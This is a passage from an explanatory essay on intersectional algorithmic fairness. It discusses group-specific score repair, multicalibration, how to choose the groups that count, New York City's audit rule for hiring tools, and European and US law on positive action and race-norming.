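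If a group's own average is 10 points below the barycenter and its attributes predict an average 6 points below, the pooled distance is 8.75 points with 55 members and 6.7 points with five. If no group may remain more than 4 points away, θ is 0.54 with 55 members and 0.40 with five, compared with 0.60 without pooling. Repair also requires ranks, so the analyst would need to pool the whole distribution. The analyst could do this by averaging the group's own quantiles with predicted quantiles, using the same weights.

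The disadvantage of pooling is that it shrinks the estimate of any effect unique to a group. If Black women face discrimination that neither Black men nor white women experience, as Crenshaw argued, a regression without interactions between race and sex attributes none of it to the combination. The group's own average restores only a fraction B of the missing effect, or 17% for a group of five, so pooling is least able to detect this discrimination when the group is small.

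Molina and Loiseau go further by bounding unfairness across intersectional groups using mainly single-attribute data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the bounds as computable certificates that scale to many attributes. They can reassure a decision maker that most groups fare similarly, but they don't identify which groups fare worse, so they can't be used to set θ for each group. The same paper argues that no earlier approach quantifies uncertainty, handles extremely sparse groups and works with any fairness measure at once.

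### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to match average outcomes within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. For example, among American Indian women with a predicted repayment rate near 80%, about 80% should repay. The algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores where predictions are too high or too low, adjusts those scores, and repeats until it finds no sizeable error.

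This can reveal errors specific to an intersection, but it requires a minimum group size. If a group of 55 is spread evenly over ten score ranges, each range has five or six people, and the standard error of a repayment rate near 80% is about 17 percentage points.

Multicalibration preserves group differences that appear in the recorded outcomes and is not designed to achieve demographic parity. Its adjustments could still help set θ. If it raises a group's average score by 3 points and the group was 6 points below the barycenter, half the distance came from prediction error, which suggests a θ of 0.5. This works only if the recorded outcomes are unbiased. Even then, using the adjusted scores directly would be simpler than converting the adjustment into a θ.

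### Collecting data for the smallest groups

Langbridge and colleagues designed a method for repairing large archives and tested it on simulated bell-shaped data, using 500 labelled records to repair 5,000 others. The smallest of the four subgroups made up 5% of the population, or about 25 of the 500 labelled records.

The repair reduced the measured difference between the protected groups by about 99% in the 500 records and 93% in the other 5,000. The remaining difference was more than four times as large in the other 5,000, partly because 500 records gave an imperfect estimate of the distributions. On real census data, a repair based on 10,000 records reduced the difference in about 35,000 others by 72% for weekly working hours and 43% for age.

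*Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024), a follow-up paper, uses the data to set each subgroup's sample size. Its method adds records from a subgroup until new ones barely change the subgroup's estimated distribution. The number of records required therefore depends on how complicated that distribution is, not on how common the subgroup is. In simulations, repair quality stayed about the same even when two of the four subgroups together made up only 2.5% of the population.

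They call it "dilution" when many attributes divide the data into subgroups too small to learn from. But their tests on real data crossed sex with education, so only one attribute was protected, and the smallest subgroup contained almost 15% of people.

This approach could make any rule for θ more reliable by improving the estimate of each group's distribution. The cost depends on how the decision maker finds people. Reaching 500 members of a group that makes up 0.25% of the population would take a random sample of about 200,000, so targeted recruitment is far cheaper. A college with only 55 American Indian women among its applicants cannot recruit more of them from the same year. It would have to combine data from several years or colleges, which works only if their score distributions are similar, or pool data across groups.

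## Which intersectional groups should count?

A decision maker can set a degree of repair only for a group that someone has already named and recorded. Someone must first decide which attributes to combine, which categories to use within each attribute, and where to place people who fit none of those categories. These decisions can change a person's repaired score as much as the choice of θ does.

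### Which attributes to combine

Fairness research has mostly used few groups. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, examined 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only seven of those papers reported results for more than one attribute.

Combining every relevant attribute produces a very long list of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, but not age. The relevant combinations also differ by place. Examples in the paper are discrimination against Roma in Hungarian housing and against people of North African descent in the French labour market.

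In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong argues that anyone who wants parity across all possible groups must keep dividing them until each contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups. But stopping earlier, she argues, protects some groups and ignores others, which repeats the fairness gerrymandering that intersectional methods are meant to prevent.

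Dividing people until each person is a separate group defeats the purpose of score repair. The barycenter is then a single point, the average score, and full repair gives everyone that score. Partial repair with the same θ for everyone moves all scores toward the average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so a college with a fixed number of places would admit the same people as before.

Kong illustrates the dilemma with a hiring algorithm trained on 25 years of a company's records. In those records, white men often succeeded and Asian women were rarely promoted. Suppose the records also show that Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees did better than Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The company must decide whether the second group needs protection too, or whether its poorer record is a coincidence.

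One answer is to protect only the attributes that the law lists. Kong objects that the law can lag behind, as it did with sexual orientation and gender identity. Another is to protect only groups with enough data, but a group may be rare in the data because of the exclusion that an audit should detect.

These objections show that neither the law nor sample size alone can settle which groups should count, but not that every stopping point is arbitrary. In the hiring example, a history of racial and sex discrimination helps explain the record of Asian women, while nothing comparable explains the gap between graduates of the two coasts. Kong is right that choosing groups is a political as well as a statistical judgement, but people can still give reasons for their choice and revise it later.

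Gasdaglis and Madva's *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* (2020) offers a way to avoid the regress by treating intersectionality as a guide for social research and for building political coalitions. On this reading, researchers should keep checking whether a finer group fares differently, but they don't have to divide every group forever.

### Testing whether a combination matters

Such checks can show that a finer division is unnecessary. *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (McCall, 2005) credits Irene Browne with the idea that complex inequality between groups is a hypothesis to test. The sociologist Leslie McCall's own research compared wages across hundreds of American cities. In 1989, the gender wage gap in Dallas was smaller than the national average for urban areas, but among college-educated people it was larger than the national average for that group. Detroit had the opposite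 pattern. A correction based on the overall gap in Dallas would therefore overlook the relatively large gap among college-educated workers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether predictions for Black women require data on Black women specifically. They trained a model on one group at a time, always with the same number of people, and scored how well it ranked Black women, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking.

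| Outcome to predict | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Long journey to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

The training group made little difference for income, but data on Black women worked best for health insurance and journeys to work. Wang and colleagues then trained the model on the best mixture of data on white women and Black men. For health insurance, this mixture did almost as well as data that included Black women, but for journeys to work it did not. The results are noisy, but they suggest that the same combination of attributes can matter for one task and not for another.

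The test measures how well a model predicts, so it cannot show whether a group's scores are too low. The closest equivalent for repair is to check whether the combination part of the raw unfairness is near zero.

Published definitions of fairness include rules that limit the number of groups. Gohar and Cheng (2023) compare these rules in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*.

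| Definition | Groups it may fail to protect |
|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues' subgroup fairness | Small groups, because their disparities receive little weight |
| Multicalibration | Groups outside a collection that an algorithm can search efficiently |
| Approximate metric fairness, which requires similar treatment for most pairs of similar people | Groups below a chosen share of the population |
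| Molina and Loiseau's probabilistic fairness | Any groups, provided that they contain few people in total |
| Differential fairness and max-min fairness, which compare the best-off and worst-off groups | None in principle, but the estimates are unreliable for small groups |

Gohar and Cheng warn that limits chosen for computational convenience can reproduce fairness gerrymandering. They recommend involving affected people in choosing the groups, and note that researchers have rarely used real data to study the groups each definition leaves out.

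### Whether small groups should count for less

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. The most important for small groups is "minimal justice", which forbids a lower standard of fairness for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. It does not require extra help for any group, so a measure that applies the same standard to all groups satisfies it.

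Kearns and colleagues' condition multiplies each group's disparity by its population share, so it tolerates larger disparities in smaller groups and may violate this requirement. The same objection applies to the rule for θ in the previous section that limits population share times distance from the barycenter. A limit of c points for every group satisfies minimal justice, because c does not depend on group size.

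Auditors can keep the same standard for every group and report how uncertain they are about each one, as Himmelreich and colleagues recommend. This answers a possible defense of the weighted condition, which is that auditors can verify it and that a promise nobody can check gives a small group little protection.

Their requirement of "consistent conceptualization" is that a measure should apply its own idea of fairness without exceptions. They argue that Molina and Loiseau's definition fails this requirement because it equates fairness with equality but allows a small number of people to face severe discrimination.

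"Incentive compatibility" means that a measure should not reward bad practice, such as avoiding data collection. Suppose a model is right for 85% of people overall but for only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. Weighting the accuracy gap by the group's share gives a disparity of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. If the auditor collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, the disparity becomes 0.014 and the model fails, although it treats the group no worse than before.

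The same requirement counts against demographic parity. If repayment rates differed between groups, a bank that knew exactly who would repay could still improve parity by deliberately making wrong predictions. This objection applies to score repair whenever the raw scores are accurate. Its supporters have to argue that the scores are biased, or that the differences come from circumstances that applicants should not be disadvantaged by.

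### Judging whether every group has enough

As an alternative to measuring equality, Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a model performs well enough for every group. Their optimist presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, while their pessimist presumes that it is unfair. If the model is right for a share m of the n people in a group, the highest standard c that the group can meet is

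optimist: c = m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

pessimist: c = m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

The group with the lowest c determines the result for the whole model. The table shows the standards for a group in which the model is right 80% of the time.

| People in the group | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% | 82% |
| 55 | 71% | 89% |
| 5 | 51% | 100% |

If the required accuracy is 75%, the optimist accepts the model for the group of 55 and the pessimist rejects it. The choice between them determines who bears the risk when data are scarce. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's caution may suit uses with greater ethical risks.

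The optimist's test can also favor a model that has been tested on fewer people. If a model is right 60% of the time, five people are too few to rule out an accuracy of 96%, while 500 people rule out anything above 64%. To see whether this happens in practice, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on increasing shares of 18 standard data sets. Both measures tended to rise as data increased, even when they added data only for the group that determined the result. But more training data also improved the models, so the incentive to avoid auditing a finished model more closely remains.

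The formulas fail for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the model is wrong about that person, m and the margin of error are both 0. A single mistake then counts as proof under both tests that the model is never right for the group. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, would allow any accuracy from 0% to 73%. Himmelreich and colleagues present their measures as illustrations and acknowledge that testing many overlapping groups needs further corrections.

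A decision maker could use the same approach to set θ. The pessimist would raise a group's θ until the data showed that its acceptance rate was high enough, while the optimist would raise it only if the data showed that the rate was too low. The pessimist would therefore tend to give small groups more repair than larger groups with the same true acceptance rate, and the optimist would tend to give them less.

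### Which categories to use within an attribute

Racial categories have their own histories. "Asian Pacific Islander" dates from the late 1960s, when an effort inspired by the Black civil rights movement united different communities under one name. A 1997 US government mandate put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories, but data sets still often combine them, even though the two groups face different stereotypes and forms of discrimination.

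As an invented example of what merging groups can do, suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that full repair weights each group by its share of the population.

| Group | Share of applicants | Raw average | Average after repair, three groups | Average after repair, Asians and Pacific Islanders merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 60 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
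| Asian | 40% | 62 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| Pacific Islander | 10% | 47 | 59.5 | 48.5 |

With three separate groups, Pacific Islanders are clearly disadvantaged and Asian applicants have the highest scores. When these two groups are merged, the combined category averages 59, one point below white applicants. Asian applicants then belong to the lower-scoring group, so repair slightly raises their average. Pacific Islanders gain only 1.5 points instead of 12.5, and no θ for the merged category can give them more.

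The merger affects white applicants too. It leaves the barycenter's average at 59.5 but widens its spread, because the combined category contains both high and low scorers. For a white applicant at the 90th percentile, full repair lowers the raw score of 72.8 to 72.3 with three groups but raises it to 73.2 with two.

However, finer categories do not always make a trained model fairer. Wang and colleagues trained five fairness algorithms on the same California census data, with Asian Pacific Islanders recorded as one group, two groups or more than ten. They measured fairness across the most detailed groups in every case. For predicting journeys to work, the fairest result came from Kearns and colleagues' method trained with two groups. Small groups may have led the algorithms to fit chance patterns, or some groups may have been similar enough to combine.

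Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using both experiments and knowledge of the context to choose training categories, but checking the results in the finest groups available. They expect that methods that adjust a model's outputs will handle many groups better, because these methods usually estimate only one or two numbers per group. This reasoning applies only partly to score repair, which needs each group's whole score distribution as well as its single θ.

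### People who do not fit the categories

Most lists of categories end with "Other", which can contain very different people. In the 2000 US census, 97% of those who chose "Other" as their race also described themselves as Hispanic, so the label partly worked as a racial category of its own. Researchers can keep people in "Other" as a separate group, assign each of them to a similar group, or leave them out. Wang and colleagues tried all three and found that keeping a separate group often gave the most accurate predictions of employment, but no option was consistently best for predicting income.

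Assigning people to groups by similarity also raises moral problems. For example, an algorithm might classify someone who identifies as non-binary as a man or a woman. Wang and colleagues advise extreme caution and mention a possible alternative, fuzzy sets, in which a person can belong partly to several categories.

Partial membership would be easy to add to the repair formula. In the four-group example, full repair changes a raw score of 48 to 62 for a Black man and to 42 for a white man. A man with the same raw score who belonged half to each group would receive the average, 52. But someone would still have to set his membership at one half, and the method would no longer preserve the order of raw scores among people who share a group.

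A change in someone's recorded identity can also change their score. Full repair adds 14 points for Black men and 2 for Black women, so a Black applicant who changed their recorded sex from male to female would lose 12 points, even with the rest of the application unchanged. Any method that repairs groups differently has this effect, and unequal degrees of repair can make the change in score larger or smaller.

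### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City has had to settle these questions in practice. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The law firm Littler (2023) reported that enforcement would begin on July 5, 2023.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), specified what an audit must calculate. It took its categories from the form on which employers report their workforce to the federal government, which has two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories. The auditor compares the sexes, then the seven racial and ethnic categories, and then all 14 combinations. Each comparison uses

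impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median of all applicants.

A sample audit in the rule shows why the combinations matter. Each ratio below compares a group with the most selected group of the same type, which for combinations is white men.

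| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 47% | 0.98 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American applicants | 41 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black men | 226 | 42% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 41% | 0.79 |

Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the 80 percent rule. The separate tables for sex and race contain no ratio that low. The contrast is much larger in the rule's other sample, which covers scores for "culture fit", where the ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women.

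The result for Native American women is based on only 17 people, of whom the tool selected seven. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule allows an auditor to omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, which here means 51 people or fewer. An auditor could omit the ratio for Native American women, which is the only one below four fifths. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

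This compromise avoids presenting a chance result as a reliable finding, but it also scrutinizes small groups less. Another option, based on the pessimist's and optimist's tests, is to publish every group's ratio with its margin of error.

Merging categories would also have changed the findings. In the first sample, Pacific Islanders have a ratio of 0.85 and Asian applicants 0.95. If the form still combined them, their joint ratio would be about 0.93, and the race table would not show the lower rate among Pacific Islanders.

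Checking the sample's tables against one another reveals a mistake. The race table gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the combined table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, which cannot average to 50%. The combined table implies an impact ratio of about 0.84 for Hispanic applicants, instead of the 0.97 in the race table.

The calculations exclude applicants of unknown race or sex, although the summary must state how many there are. In the first sample there are 250, almost 9% of everyone the tool assessed and nearly 15 times the number of Native American women. If an employer records the race and sex of fewer applicants, a disparity can disappear from the tables without any change in how the tool treats people. Himmelreich and colleagues require measures to be incentive compatible, which rules out those that improve for this reason.

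The same problem affects score repair more directly, because it cannot calculate a new score for someone whose group is unknown. Even if that person's score is left unchanged, they can lose a place when repair raises other people's scores and the number of places is fixed.

The rule is a limited test of fairness. It requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It also leaves out age, disability and every other attribute except race, ethnicity and sex. A decision maker who adopted its categories would set 14 values of θ but could not use them to correct a disadvantage specific to older Black women.

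### Groups or structures?

Some scholars argue that the search for the right list of groups misunderstands intersectionality. Cho, Crenshaw and McCall (2013) describe a debate over whether the theory's subject is fixed by identity or continually shaped by institutions and social structures. Kong takes the second view. She argues that Black women's disadvantage comes from racism and sexism acting together, and that fairness research too often studies the labels "Black" and "woman" instead. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of AI fairness research, likewise concludes that the field often reduces intersectionality to fairness across subgroups.

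Kong cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three commercial face recognition systems misclassified the gender of 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Equalising the error rates would not address the causes of this gap. A structural analysis would examine why the training images contained so few darker-skinned women, who chose the images and under what working conditions, and why nobody at the companies noticed.

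Structures also determine which groups the data contain. Kong recounts the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary design scholar, with airport body scanners. The security officer must press a button for male or female, and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as abnormal either way. If the system does not record non-binary travellers as a group, no one can equalise false alarms for them or set a θ for them.

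Some methods can protect groups that nobody has named. Gohar and Cheng describe training methods that minimise the highest average error of any group above a certain size, without using group labels. In one, a second model searches for types of people for whom the first makes many mistakes, and the types it found included Black women. These methods may fit random noise, and they can miss a group that other data do not help identify. They also produce a new model, so they do not supply the group labels and ranks that score repair requires.

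### Whether parity is enough

Kong also denies that parity amounts to fairness. In her example, 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which Black people receive about 1% of US doctorates. If the programme admitted one third of each group, it would take ten white men and one Black woman, which would preserve the imbalance. Kong argues that a fair programme might admit two or all three of the Black women.

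Score repair usually cannot give Black women a higher admission rate than white men. Repair cannot move a group past the barycenter, so if Black women start below it, white men start above it and their scores have the same spread, repair can at most make the two rates equal. Someone who accepts Kong's argument needs a different method, such as adding points or reserving places.

Wang and colleagues raise a related concern that fairness algorithms can narrow the gaps between groups without changing which groups do worse. They trained five fairness algorithms to predict high incomes and compared how well each identified high earners among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The largest gap between groups fell from 14 percentage points in an ordinary model to 3 in the best case. Yet under every algorithm, the group with the fewest high earners still did worse on average than the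 group with the most. If many employers use models with the same small bias, they will repeatedly disadvantage the same people.

On this criterion, uniform partial repair does badly because it keeps the groups in their original order. Group-specific repair can change the order, but the change is not necessarily an improvement. In the four-group example, setting θ to 0.9 for Black men alone changes the order only by putting Black women at the bottom.

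### In defence of subgroup measures

Some researchers who measure fairness across subgroups also consider its social context. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) developed differential fairness from an analysis of intersectionality in the humanities and law as well as in statistics, and they state that fairness is not purely technical. Their measure also covers groups too small for other definitions to protect.

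McCall gives a broader defence of using categories. She distinguishes three approaches to intersectionality:

- Anticategorical research questions the categories themselves, because they simplify social life and can help to create inequality.
- Intracategorical research studies one neglected group in depth, such as Black women who have experienced domestic violence.
- Intercategorical research provisionally accepts existing categories in order to measure inequality among all the groups they define.

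Subgroup measures and score repair belong to the intercategorical approach. McCall argues that this approach is compatible with feminist theory because researchers can treat categories as imperfect and changing while still using them to document inequality. She needed categories to find the opposite patterns in Dallas and Detroit.

Her defence applies more clearly to measurement than to repair. A researcher can later correct an analysis that used a crude category, but a lender who used one to change scores will already have accepted some applicants and rejected others.

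Kong accepts that parity across subgroups is a step forward. She calls it "weak" fairness because it removes bias from an algorithm after the fact, and contrasts it with "strong" fairness, which uses algorithms to oppose injustice. When researchers reply that ending oppression is beyond their scope, she answers that they are not solely responsible for it, but that their systems affect prison sentences, jobs and loans. She recommends that they work with other disciplines and the communities concerned.

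The two approaches can also support each other. A table of selection rates can show that Asian women fare badly but not why, and the main argument for group-specific repair depends on whether biased measurement is the cause. Finding out requires studying how institutions produced the scores. Such a study may also show that repair is the wrong remedy. *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in some cases the principled choice may be not to deploy a system.

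## Who should set the parameters, and may they differ by race or sex?

US law forbids employers to adjust applicants' test scores by race or sex, so an American employer cannot lawfully set θ above 0 for such groups. European law is more permissive, provided that individual circumstances can override the adjustment. The researchers who proposed group-specific repair also offered guidance on setting θ and a legal defence of it, but they wrote both mainly with a single θ in mind.

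### Guidance on choosing θ

Zehlike and colleagues recommend a high θ when there is reason to think the scores are biased and no reliable record of the truth exists, and a lower one when the scores seem accurate. They also suggest a higher θ for decisions that shape people's prospects for years, such as college admissions and large loans, or that affect basic needs such as housing and health insurance. They liken these decisions to scholarships, which enable future achievement. A lower θ may suit decisions that mainly reward past performance, which they liken to awards.

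They tentatively group job applications with the awards, which is debatable because a job also determines a person's income and prospects for years. For criminal sentencing, they recommend a different measure based on error rates.

Hacker and colleagues give stricter advice. They would allow a low θ only if the scores are very likely to be correct and the decision does not affect basic resources or capabilities. Decisions about housing or education could therefore require a high θ even when the scores are accurate.

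The law offers a more concrete target. A decision maker can raise θ until selection rates satisfy the 80 percent rule, or the 75 percent threshold that, according to Zehlike and colleagues, legal scholars use in Europe. Both figures are rough guides for identifying what US law calls disparate impact and EU law calls indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a practice if it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, but larger disparities are harder to justify.

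This guidance does not determine a separate θ for each group. The importance of a decision is the same for every applicant, so it is not a reason for the degrees to differ. Suspected bias can differ between groups, but the guidance includes no way to convert an amount of bias into a θ. The 80 percent rule limits the ratio between selection rates, and many combinations of θ satisfy it. The table shows two such combinations for the four-group example, in which a college admits the top half of all applicants.

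| Degrees of repair | White women | White men | Black women | Black men | Lowest rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 for everyone | 54% | 53% | 49% | 44% | 0.81 |
| 0.93 for white women, 0.88 for white men, 0 for Black women, 0.87 for Black men | 55% | 55% | 44% | 45% | 0.80 |

Black men have the lowest admission rate under the first policy and Black women under the second. The 80 percent rule is not a basis for preferring either policy.

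### Who should choose

Zehlike and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of θ to broad democratic debate, and they think legislatures could discuss it even though it is a mathematical parameter. An impartial party, guided by legislation, would then set the exact value and repair the scores. This party could be a private firm, as in financial auditing, or a government agency. They acknowledge that either could have conflicts of interest or be influenced by the companies it oversees. Hacker and colleagues consider leaving decision makers free to choose within the law, but suggest that legislators, regulators or courts might set thresholds or exact values in areas such as education and housing.

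A legislature could debate one θ for college admissions, but debating a separate θ for each of the 14 combinations of race and sex in New York City's audit rule would be much harder. The right values would also differ between colleges, because they depend on how far each group is from the barycenter. Changing one group's θ can also affect other groups. In the four-group example, Black women lose places when only Black men's θ rises.

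It would be more workable for the legislature to set a common rule and for an agency to calculate each θ from the data. The legislature could decide, for example, how far any group may remain from the barycenter, or what evidence of bias justifies a correction. It could also set the priorities directly. Under the earlier priority rule, θ = 0.9 gives a group's remaining distance nine times as much weight as the cost of moving its scores. An elected body is better placed than a software team to defend that choice.

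In practice, companies often set the parameters. In their later work on combining fairness criteria, Zehlike and colleagues call the weights "a deeply normative choice" and note that the EU's AI Act leaves the balancing of competing risks mainly to developers.

In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, the legal scholar Thomas Nachbar objects to treating legal fairness as something to optimise. He argues that discrimination law generally works as a side constraint, which rules out certain ways of making decisions whatever their results. Zehlike and colleagues describe θ as a way to trade off the amount of correction against the risk of liability. Their description fits indirect discrimination, where the size of a disparity affects whether a court will accept it, but not a rule that bans any use of race or sex, because even a small adjustment breaks such a rule.

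### Is adjustable repair a quota?

Zehlike and colleagues say that fixed minority quotas at the selection stage would fail under both EU and US law. They argue that repair differs from a quota because θ sets how far the groups' scores move toward each other, not how many people from each group are admitted. If a group performs better one year, more of its members can win places.

This is true of partial repair but not of full repair. At θ = 1, every group has the same selection rate, so a group that makes up 10% of the applicants receives 10% of the places however well it scores. Partial repair also becomes more like a quota as θ rises. In the four-group example at θ = 0.9, if Black men's raw scores improve, their repaired scores improve by only about a third as much.

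Their other argument is that repair starts from each applicant's qualifications, as measured by the raw score, and that a human decision maker can overrule the result. But the adjustment itself depends directly on group membership. When the groups' distributions have the same shape, as in the four-group example,

repaired score = raw score + θ_k × (barycenter's mean − group k's mean).

The table applies this formula to four applicants who all have a raw score of 50.

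| Degrees of repair | White woman | White man | Black woman | Black man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 45 | 47 | 51 | 57 |
| 0.9 for Black men, 0.5 for the rest | 45 | 47 | 51 | 62.6 |

These applicants differ only in their recorded race and sex. Uniform repair already creates gaps of up to 12 points between them, and extra repair for Black men raises the maximum to 17.6. Giving every group the same θ therefore does not mean treating individuals alike.

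### What European courts allow

In EU law, measures that favour a disadvantaged group are called positive action, and the leading judgments on them by the Court of Justice of the European Union concern sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in parts of the public service where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference in North Rhine-Westphalia because reasons specific to an individual man could override it. In *Badeck* (2000), it was more lenient about access to training places and job interviews, which come before the final selection.

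Applying a formula to everyone in a group resembles the automatic preference in *Kalanke*. Zehlike and colleagues accept this and therefore call for human review. Hacker and colleagues propose an "attenuated Marschall standard", under which people would review only cases of particular legal interest, such as individual hardship. They argue that reviewing every change in a large data set would cost too much. The proposal would weaken the existing rule, since *Marschall* requires an objective assessment in each case.

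The workload would be large. Suppose 10,000 people with evenly spread scores apply to the college in the earlier two-group example. Halfway repair then gives places to 1,250 applicants who would otherwise have been rejected and takes them from 1,250 others.

Human review also conflicts with another part of the original proposal, in which the decision maker never works from the raw scores. Someone who sees only repaired scores cannot tell whose position has changed. Either the impartial agent would have to do the review, or the decision maker would need to see both the raw and the repaired scores.

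In *Abrahamsson* (2000), which Zehlike and colleagues do not discuss in their legal analysis, the court rejected a Swedish rule that allowed a university to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one. The ruling creates a further difficulty for score repair, which regularly moves people ahead of others who had higher raw scores. Defenders of repair have to argue that the raw scores do not accurately measure who is better qualified, and this requires evidence of bias for each group that receives an adjustment.

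Insurance is another difficult case. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices. Zehlike and colleagues suggest that insurers could comply by fully repairing risk scores across the sexes. Suppose men's risk scores average 60 and women's 50, and the two groups are the same size and have distributions of the same shape. Full repair then lowers every man's score by 5 points and raises every woman's by 5.

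If the insurer's model had added 10 points to every man's score because of his sex, the repair removes them, and otherwise identical drivers pay the same. But if the gap comes from driving records, a man and a woman with the same raw score of 55 end up at 50 and 60. The woman then pays more because of her sex, which is the kind of difference the judgment was meant to end.

### Combined grounds in European law

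Zehlike and colleagues cite *Parris* (2016) as evidence that intersectionality is a pressing legal problem, but the court ruled against the claimant, David Parris. He was a retired lecturer at Trinity College Dublin who wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, when Parris was over 60, so no gay man of his age could have met the condition there.

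The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age. It then held that a combination of grounds cannot amount to discrimination when neither ground does so on its own. Its Advocate General, Juliane Kokott, had advised the opposite. The American district court in *DeGraffenreid* had reasoned similarly to the court. Several US courts have since disagreed with *DeGraffenreid*, beginning with the appeals court in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), which accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women.

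*Parris* makes single-attribute results legally important in Europe. If a lender accepts only Black men and white women, as in the fairness gerrymandering example, a Black woman who relies on the overall rates by race and by sex may be unable to prove discrimination on either ground. She could still argue that the lender treats her worse than a white woman because of race. The judgment does not stop a lender from correcting intersectional disparities, but it weakens the argument that the law requires it to.

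The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which EU countries had to put into national law by June 7, 2026, partly changes this. It defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on a combination of sex and one or more other protected grounds. The directive concerns equal pay for men and women, so it would apply to a score that sets salaries but not to one that decides who gets a loan. The definition excludes combinations that don't include sex, such as ethnicity and disability. It also does not oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex, so the available pay data may not be enough to support a worker's claim of intersectional discrimination.

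### The American ban on adjusting test scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, is the clearest legal obstacle to score repair. Employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). The section applies to hiring and promotion and has no exception for small adjustments or for tests known to be biased.

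Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop what was known as race-norming. Public employment offices had given jobseekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and ranked them by their percentile within their racial group. In an example from the National Academies, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile of their groups, so they had the same priority for referral to a job. Employers received the percentiles but not the applicants' race.

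Race-norming ranks people in the same order as full repair, because a fully repaired score depends only on a person's rank within their group and rises with that rank. Zehlike and colleagues write that their college example "easily carries over" to hiring, but the US Congress has expressly prohibited race-norming in hiring. Hacker and colleagues later acknowledged that the ban makes repair after scoring difficult to justify in employment.

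The psychologist Linda Gottfredson criticised the scientific case for race-norming in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*. She argues that valid, unbiased tests will often produce racial disparities for as long as groups differ in job-related skills. Employers can then often avoid disparate impact only by treating people differently by race, which is also unlawful. On this view, the raw scores are accurate, the right θ is 0, and a defender of repair has to show that the particular test is biased.

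A court might have to decide whether a score that a model derives from résumés is an "employment related test" and therefore covered by the ban. Even if it is not, Title VII still generally prohibits treating applicants differently by race or sex.

Employers may sometimes consider sex without changing a score. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the promotion of a woman who scored 73 in her interview over a man who scored 75, under a voluntary affirmative action plan. On June 30, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, announced that it had withdrawn its guidelines on such plans. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not overturn *Johnson*. But the guidelines had given employers a good-faith defence against challenges to their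 plans, as DLA Piper's *US federal* explains, so relying on the decision is now riskier.

### College admissions and loans

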